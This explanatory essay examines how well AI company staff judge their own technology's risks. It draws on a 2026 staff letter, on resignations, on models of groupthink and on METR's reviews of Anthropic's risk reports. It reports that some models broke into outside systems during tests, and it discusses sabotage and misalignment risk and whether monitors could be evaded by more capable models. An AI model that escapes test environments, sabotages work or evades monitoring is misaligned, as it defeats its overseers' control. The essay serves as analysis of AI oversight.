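The Google figure is the least reliable, because people from all over Google signed and the whole company employs far more than 10,219 people. Anthropic's share may be higher because Amodei's signature encouraged others to sign, but a company known for caution also attracts people who were worried before they joined, and the table isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

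It also doesn't show that 90% of Anthropic's staff disagreed. Many may not have heard of the letter in time, and Mowshowitz notes that the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and brought back Altman. Besides loyalty to him and fear for the company, they had a financial reason to sign, because a planned sale of their shares was in doubt. Nothing comparable encouraged the 2026 signatories, and their request was much more abstract.

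The wording also leaves some doubt about what people meant by signing. Marks wrote that the intent behind the letter was staff's desperate wish to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that he had talked to many of the signatories and thought "they don't want a pause". Both could be right about the people they know, because people who want to stop now could sign the same text as people who want only the option of stopping, which may never be used.

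Mowshowitz admired this as skilful drafting. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about extinction from AI, called it "softpedaling". He objected to the opening, in which the signatories say that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this is "not guaranteed". He compared it to a bridge for which experts' estimates of the chance of collapse ranged from 2% to over 90%, and argued that its engineers would look bad if they began by saying that it could create dramatically better commutes.

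Soares has identified a real drawback of collecting signatures. The 13 people who wrote in 2024 could mention the risk of extinction because they didn't need a thousand colleagues and two companies to agree. The larger group got more attention from Washington by saying less than many of its members thought. Some signatories went further in their public comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race", and his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now half wished it were harder. But only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left a public comment, so most have put their names only to the cautious text.

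### How much a resignation proves

Before Coxon, more senior people had made much the same argument at least four times since 2023 (Fortune, 2026). The enormous audience for his posts shows that the public had become more receptive, but it doesn't make him more likely to be right.

El Observador counts 12 people who left OpenAI or Anthropic with public warnings or criticism between 2021 and September 2026. That is fewer than one for every 1,300 of the two companies' combined 16,040 staff on LinkedIn in July 2026, but neither number is quite right for the comparison. The count leaves out Brundage, and it excludes people such as Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI without publicly blaming safety. The staff figure comes from a time when both companies were far larger than they had been for most of that period. It would be more useful to compare the count with everyone who left, including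 those who said nothing, but outsiders don't have that total.

Even an exact count of public resignations would be weak evidence of how many employees share the leavers' views. Twelve resignations would imply 240 worried employees if 5% of worried staff eventually resign in public, but 1,200 if only 1% do. That percentage surely depends on things other than belief, such as employees' savings, visas and children, and whether they like attention.

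Some people who quit in protest continue the same work elsewhere. Three of El Observador's 12, Benjamin Mann, Jan Leike and Todor Markov, had left OpenAI and were at Anthropic when they signed the July letter. They had objected to how one company was building AGI and went to help another build it. That shows either good judgement about which company was safer or an attachment to the work that survived their disappointment, depending on whether Anthropic deserves their trust. Coxon, by contrast, said he was leaving the industry.

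At least four of the people who signed on the first day, or about one in 280, had left their companies by the end of September: Coxon, O'Callahan, and the Google DeepMind researchers Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels. The letter gave the other signatories no reason to resign, so staying doesn't show that they lacked the courage to act on their beliefs. They had asked governments to prepare for a slowdown, and someone can consistently want that while believing that she does more good inside the company than outside it.

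That is Marks's position, and it may be correct. If he and every other worried safety researcher left, the companies would probably keep training models with fewer people checking them. But the belief is also convenient for someone who likes the job, so it helps to know what would change his mind. A safety researcher who stays can make her reason testable by writing down what she expects to achieve in the next year and asking someone outside the company to compare it with what happened. Without that comparison, she could say "I can do more good here" whether she had prevented a disaster or achieved nothing.

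Employees who leave are therefore a biased sample of what staff believe, and so are those who sign letters or reply to viral posts. A survey could do better without asking anyone to trust their employer with the answer. In one method, each employee tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully whether they believe that their company is acting irresponsibly. No one can tell what any individual believes, because a "yes" may come from the coin. But if a share p of staff believe it, the share who answer "yes" should be about

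0.5 + 0.5p

If 65% say "yes", then p is about 30%. The researchers could compare this with the share of randomly chosen colleagues who say "yes" to the same question under their own names. The difference would be an estimate of the share of employees who believe something about their company that they won't say openly.

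## Whether AI company staff judge their own technology accurately

A coin-toss survey could show what AI company staff believe, but not whether they are right. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, thinks even the safety researchers are often wrong. In 2026 he wrote that they form beliefs inside the companies in an "extremely distorted" way, and that people should consider this before taking such a job. He based this on impressions rather than data, but he was criticising his own profession while working in it.

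### What Gao thinks goes wrong

Some of the distortions on Gao's list come from what the companies reward. A safety researcher does better if her work also makes models more capable or can go into a product. In his replies to Vojta Kovařík's *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, Gao wrote that a safety project at OpenAI gets a huge boost if it will improve capabilities or prevent an embarrassing failure in the model the company is currently selling. Research on controlling much more powerful systems may do neither.

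Researchers also have little incentive to ask how a method that works now might fail later. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of a model's attempts to cheat. Its inventor could spend six months testing whether a much cleverer model would evade it, but the result might undermine her own success. Gao thought that staff trust what they can see far more than abstract arguments, which makes such questions easier to put off. He added that people on LessWrong, an online forum where many warn about AI, could do with slightly more of this preference for what they can see.

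Gao said staff also come to assume that it is good for their company to go faster and win, and he singled out Anthropic as especially bad for this. He thought staff can lose ambition too, because someone who makes a tiny improvement to a product with a billion users can always tell an impressive story about her impact, so she may never attempt anything harder. He also thought staff overrate what they learn inside the company and underrate work done elsewhere.

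Gao also made a claim about predictions, which makes all this easier to check. He said that typical staff often underpredict both progress in AI capabilities and alarming failures of alignment, and that he didn't think this was a coincidence.

The two errors call for different explanations. Wishful thinking could explain why employees with shares underpredict failures, since they have a reason to hope that models won't misbehave. But they also profit when models improve quickly, so wishful thinking should make them overpredict progress. Perhaps they fear rapid progress more than they want the money, or perhaps they just assume, as most people do, that next year will be much like this one.

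One reader replied that plenty of people outside the companies had also underpredicted capabilities. The scored forecasts support this, since the superforecasters underpredicted them even more than the specialists did. Underpredicting capabilities is therefore weak evidence about how working at an AI company affects people. Underpredicting alarming failures would be stronger evidence, but Gao gave no examples or figures, and other readers asked him for some.

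Another suggestion was that staff call a released model their most aligned yet because they are comparing it with unreleased models that behave much worse. If so, the comparison could be accurate and still give the public too favourable an impression of the released model.

### Distortion among the critics

Gao accepted that the forum LessWrong has its own distortions, in roughly the opposite direction, but thought it was much closer to sane. He advised people to spend time in both places and try to correct for the distortions of each.

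A reader objected that this resembles the fallacy of assuming that the truth lies in the middle. Anyone can feel balanced by choosing the two extremes afterwards. Someone who hears 1% from her colleagues and 90% from a forum may settle on 45%, but the average of two bad estimates can also be bad. Spending time with both groups is more useful for hearing arguments than for finding a midpoint.

One participant in the same discussion worried that the two sides could accuse each other of bias forever, because they start from different assumptions. The participant guessed that a skilled, neutral investigator with plenty of time would find more distortion inside the companies, but admitted that this would be very hard to demonstrate. Nobody has carried out such an investigation.

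### Sincere staff in an irresponsible company

Kovařík argues that a company can act recklessly even if every employee is decent. In his example, a company has to choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. Financially, the end of the world is no worse for shareholders than bankruptcy, because they lose everything in both cases. The first option therefore costs them 10% of the company's value on average. If losing 20% of its market share lowers the company's value by 20%, the second option costs them more, so a company that cared only about money would choose the first.

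Biased hiring, even if nobody plans it, could leave a company with employees who underestimate the risk of its technology and so don't refuse to build it. Suppose the true risk is 10% and 100 applicants estimate it honestly. Thirty say 2%, 40 say 10% and 30 say 18%, so on average they are right. If the company hires only the 30 who say 2%, its staff will all sincerely believe the risk is a fifth of what it is. Gao wrote that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who do join often become very stressed and leave.

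To discover the problem, a new employee in this example would have to ask applicants who turned the job down, because her colleagues all agree with her.

In Kovařík's other main mechanism, the staff judge the danger correctly but can't act on it. Suppose ten engineers oppose a launch, and the company will replace anyone who refuses to work on it. Each can reason that her refusal would change nothing, so all ten comply, although the company could hardly launch if all ten refused. Kovařík thinks people should still refuse, since replacing them takes time and the substitutes are presumably no better, or the company would have hired them first.

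He also suggested that a company could divide the facts needed to recognise a danger among teams that rarely talk to each other. Gao doubted that this had mattered much so far, though he said teams in big companies stop talking to each other unless someone works hard to prevent it.

Kovařík offered these mechanisms as possibilities, not as a description of any real company. Gao's replies suggest something more ordinary. He guessed that the vast majority of people at OpenAI don't consider extinction from AGI a serious possibility, and that a majority may not really take AGI seriously. A reader found this insane because the heads of AI companies talk about extinction so often. Gao answered that for most people a job is just a job, and asked whether the average Amazon employee has strong opinions about delivery drones. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, which made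 it hard to maintain a shared outlook.

If he is right, much of what looks like biased judgement at OpenAI is people not having thought about the question. In principle, that is easier to fix than a belief someone wants to keep. But not thinking about extinction is comfortable, and Robert Wilson's colleagues at Los Alamos were also too busy to think.

Another commenter on Kovařík's essay described staff who accept their company is taking a risk but think it is worth it, because the company would use its power better than whoever replaced it. The commenter found it worrying that people at so many different companies believe this. If staff at two rival companies each think the other company would be worse, at least one group is wrong.

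### When denial spreads

A company can hire people who already share a mistaken belief. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou explains how colleagues who start out realistic can come to ignore the same bad news. Everyone in his model receives the same information, which rules out the usual explanation that people copy others who may know more.

Several people work on a joint project. News arrives that is good with probability q and bad otherwise. Each person either accepts the news or puts it out of her mind, then decides whether to keep working, which takes effort. The work is worth θ_H if the news was good and θ_L if it was bad. Each person's final result depends on her own work, with weight α, and on the average of the others' work, with weight 1 − α.

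Until the result arrives, her mood depends on what she expects it to be, so ignoring bad news makes her happier for a while. She is worse off later, because she has kept working on something she should have dropped.

The effect of her colleagues' denial depends on θ_L. If it is positive, the project does some good even after bad news, so their misplaced enthusiasm benefits her and makes the truth easier to face. If it is negative, the work they carry on with does damage that she will share. The truth is then more painful, and she has more reason to ignore it too. Bénabou calls this the Mutually Assured Delusion principle. He shows that a group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial, for some strengths of feeling about the future, when

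(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

The harm that other people's denial does to each person has to be large compared with the chance of bad news multiplied by the gap between the good and bad values.

Suppose two engineers are building a system together. The news has a 90% chance of being good, and the project is worth 10 if the news is good and −10 if it is bad. Each engineer's result depends equally on her own work and her colleague's, so α is 0.5. Working lowers an engineer's total by 1, ignoring the news doesn't directly lower it, and anticipation counts for half as much as the result. The condition holds, because 0.1 × 20 = 2 is less than 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the news is bad, one engineer's total is as follows.

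| | Her colleague accepts the news | Her colleague ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts it | 0 | −7.5 |
| She ignores it | −1 | −7 |

If both accept the news, they stop and lose nothing. If only her colleague carries on, she loses 5, plus another 2.5 from dreading that loss. If only she carries on, she loses 5, plus 1 from the effort, but she gains 5 from looking forward to the result of 10 that she expected.

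If both carry on, each loses 10 and spends 1. People who habitually ignore bad news know that their optimism may be misplaced, so each expects only 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and anticipating this is worth 4 to each.

She therefore does best to accept the news if her colleague accepts it (0 against −1) and to ignore it if her colleague ignores it (−7 against −7.5). They are much worse off when both ignore it than when both accept it, but neither gains by accepting it alone. If she worked alone and bore the whole loss of 10, she would accept the news.

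The same table could describe two AI companies. If one continues after an alarming test result, the other's staff face the danger even if they stop, so they are more tempted to believe the result was a fluke. Bénabou also finds that denial is more likely when people have more at stake in the group and fewer ways out of it. Unvested equity and friends at work would both have this effect. The public has no way out of an AI catastrophe either, so on this model outsiders should also be tempted to ignore the danger.

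Bénabou's model also implies that denial or realism spreads from leaders to subordinates, because leaders' decisions affect subordinates more than the reverse. The deciding factor in the model is whether leaders carry on with the project, and OpenAI's leaders mostly have. The model may therefore fit OpenAI even if its leaders warn of extinction and most of its staff are unconcerned.

The model shows that shared denial is possible, but not that it occurs at any AI company. Bénabou cites evidence that before the 2008 crash, mid-level managers who worked on packaging mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. They were also slower to sell as prices fell, so any extra knowledge they had about mortgages did not protect them. Because they risked their own money, their confidence was probably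 sincere.

Bénabou argues that once bad news arrives, everyone in a company may prefer to silence whoever reports it, including people who would earlier have supported rules to protect whistleblowers. This suggests that a company should protect dissent in advance, for example by adopting such rules.

### How much insiders know

Company staff can defend their judgement by saying that they know things their critics don't. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, tried to estimate how large this advantage is in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* He counted only information that helps to make AI go well. He estimated that the information from a job at a frontier AI company would be as useful to him as learning now everything he would otherwise learn over the next two and a half months or so.

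He reached it by considering three kinds of knowledge. The most valuable was knowledge of safety work and of the companies themselves, such as how they train a model's character and how their leaders react to signs of misalignment. The second was knowledge of what new models can do. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept its first reasoning model secret for about ten months, but competition has since made companies release models sooner. He ranked technical secrets last because he thought few of them affected safety.

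The figure is one person's guess, though it was close to the median answer of the company staff he asked. He would like someone to run a proper survey. He is unusually well connected and hears a lot of gossip from researchers, so staff must have a larger advantage over an ordinary critic than over him. Some staff told him that inside information had moderately changed their views on misalignment, and others that it had made little difference.

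Getting information two and a half months before outsiders helps staff predict which model will top a benchmark at Christmas. It helps much less with predicting whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, for which well-informed people's probability estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. If an employee is far less worried about the long-term danger than an outside specialist, secret information is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

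The lead may have grown since Shlegeris wrote. He expected companies to become more secretive if AI began to speed up their own research. By November, Anthropic was using three unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It had finished training the first of them in July. Faster progress also means that more happens in two and a half months than it used to.

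### Ellsberg's warning

Secret information can also make people worse at learning. Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Henry Kissinger about this in 1968. Kissinger was about to enter the White House and would soon receive intelligence that few people knew existed.

Ellsberg told Kissinger that he would soon think everyone without access to secret reports was a fool. After two or three years he would notice that the reports left out a great deal and were often wrong, but until then he would find it hard to learn from anyone who hadn't seen them. Whenever an expert gave him advice, he would wonder what the expert would say with the same information. This would be so tiring that he would stop listening and think only about what he wanted the expert to believe. Ellsberg said he had seen this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself.

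In 1970 Ellsberg urged Kissinger to read the Pentagon Papers. Kissinger asked whether there was really anything to learn from them, since his own team made policy very differently. Ellsberg brought up decisions that outside critics saw as similar mistakes, such as that spring's invasion of Cambodia. Kissinger said the invasion had happened for very complicated reasons, and Ellsberg replied that officials had given the same reasons for every bad decision on Vietnam in 20 years. Ellsberg remembered Kissinger objecting at one point that the critics "didn't have clearances".

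Someone in the discussion of Gao's claim said the warning matched their own experience exactly. They added that most people at AI companies have worked there for less than two or three years, so by Ellsberg's timetable they haven't yet learned how little they can learn from the secrets. The parallel is loose, because AI staff can read their critics online and many argue with them daily. But an employee can still dismiss a critic by thinking he would feel differently if he had seen the new model. To guard against this, she could ask which fact the critic lacks and whether it would change his argument.

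### METR's checks on Anthropic

METR has checked several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an argument about misalignment. Its main steps are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment running through all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if the models did misbehave. Anthropic concluded that the risk from misalignment was low as of July.

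In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public could tell.

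Staff who underestimate how often their tests give false reassurance will be too confident that the risk is low, even if they turn out to be right. Suppose someone is 80% confident that the risk is low before seeing any tests, and that the tests give a reassuring result 95% of the time when it is. If they also give one 60% of the time when the risk is high, a reassuring result should raise her confidence only to about 86%. If they do so only 10% of the time, it should raise her confidence to about 97%.

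Three other METR reviews in 2026 followed a similar pattern. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) dates from March. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claims about AI that automates research, and it returned to that subject in November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

| METR's review | Danger | Anthropic's rating | METR's view of the rating | Main criticism |
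|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low | Agreed | Several supporting claims were weak |
| May | Automated research | Very low | Agreed | The evidence did not adequately support the conclusion |
| October | Misalignment | Low | Agreed, as a best guess | The evidence was far from adequate |
| November | Automated research | Low | Agreed | The models had plausibly passed an early warning threshold |

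On this record, Anthropic's staff have not been badly wrong about the danger so far, but they have repeatedly claimed more support for their conclusions than METR could find. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict this, but we would also expect it from honest people doing a new kind of assessment in a hurry. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, the conclusion that they are safe will become less reliable as they improve.

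Anthropic has also revised its assessment of its own technology for the worse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters that block dangerous questions about chemistry and biology. Disclosing the gap was honest, but for most of a year staff had wrongly believed that this protection was fully in place.

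They were similarly surprised by the models that broke into outside systems. In July, Anthropic reported three break-ins after searching about 141,000 test records. In August, it found a fourth while gathering records for METR, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). The first search had missed a set of tests with internet access. A second search, of about 481 million records, found no other incidents as serious.

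Anthropic's public explanation was too reassuring at first. In a letter to Congress, it said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. The claim had some basis, because a faulty set-up had connected the models to the internet after they were told they were in a simulation, but Anthropic later withdrew it. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies for a living, included the letter in a list of complaints that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better.

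METR is not a perfectly neutral judge. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. They also work in a building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties this close would have to withdraw from an audit. Friendship can bias a reviewer as it does a colleague, so METR's agreement with Anthropic is weaker evidence than a stranger's. Its criticisms are stronger evidence, since friendship would have discouraged them.

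Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review but didn't, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after its comments. But they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check whether that version left anything out.

### Staff against outsiders

In November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The investigation offers a rare chance to compare outsiders' expectations with what insiders had been reporting.

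Insiders judged the acceleration of AI development better than outsiders did. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the outside researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put it at 1.5 or more. Mowshowitz thinks outsiders should have believed the insiders who kept saying that progress was fast. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

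Gao was talking about predictions, whereas Anthropic was estimating its current speed from its own data, so this doesn't refute him. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's answer. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details would help competitors go faster.

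Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. This doesn't necessarily contradict the figure of 1.9, because the two measure different things. If AI made just over half of the research process 12 times faster and left the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged, the whole process would be about 1.9 times faster. The figure of 12 is still weak evidence, because it comes from informal polls and interviews in which staff estimated their own productivity.

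No survey or tournament settles whether AI company staff judge their technology better or worse than outsiders do. The tournaments grouped people by expertise and forecasting record, not by employer, and METR's investigation covered one company. Public statements don't settle it either, because the employees who say the risk is high chose to speak and may not represent their colleagues.

A fair test would be to ask randomly chosen staff and well-connected outsiders the same questions each January, and score their answers in December. Some questions should be about capabilities and others about alarming failures, such as how many times a model will break out of a test environment. If both groups underpredicted capabilities but only the staff underpredicted failures, Gao's complaint would look right. Staff hear about some failures early, so they should predict failures better than the outsiders,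 and merely equal scores would be a bad sign about their judgement.
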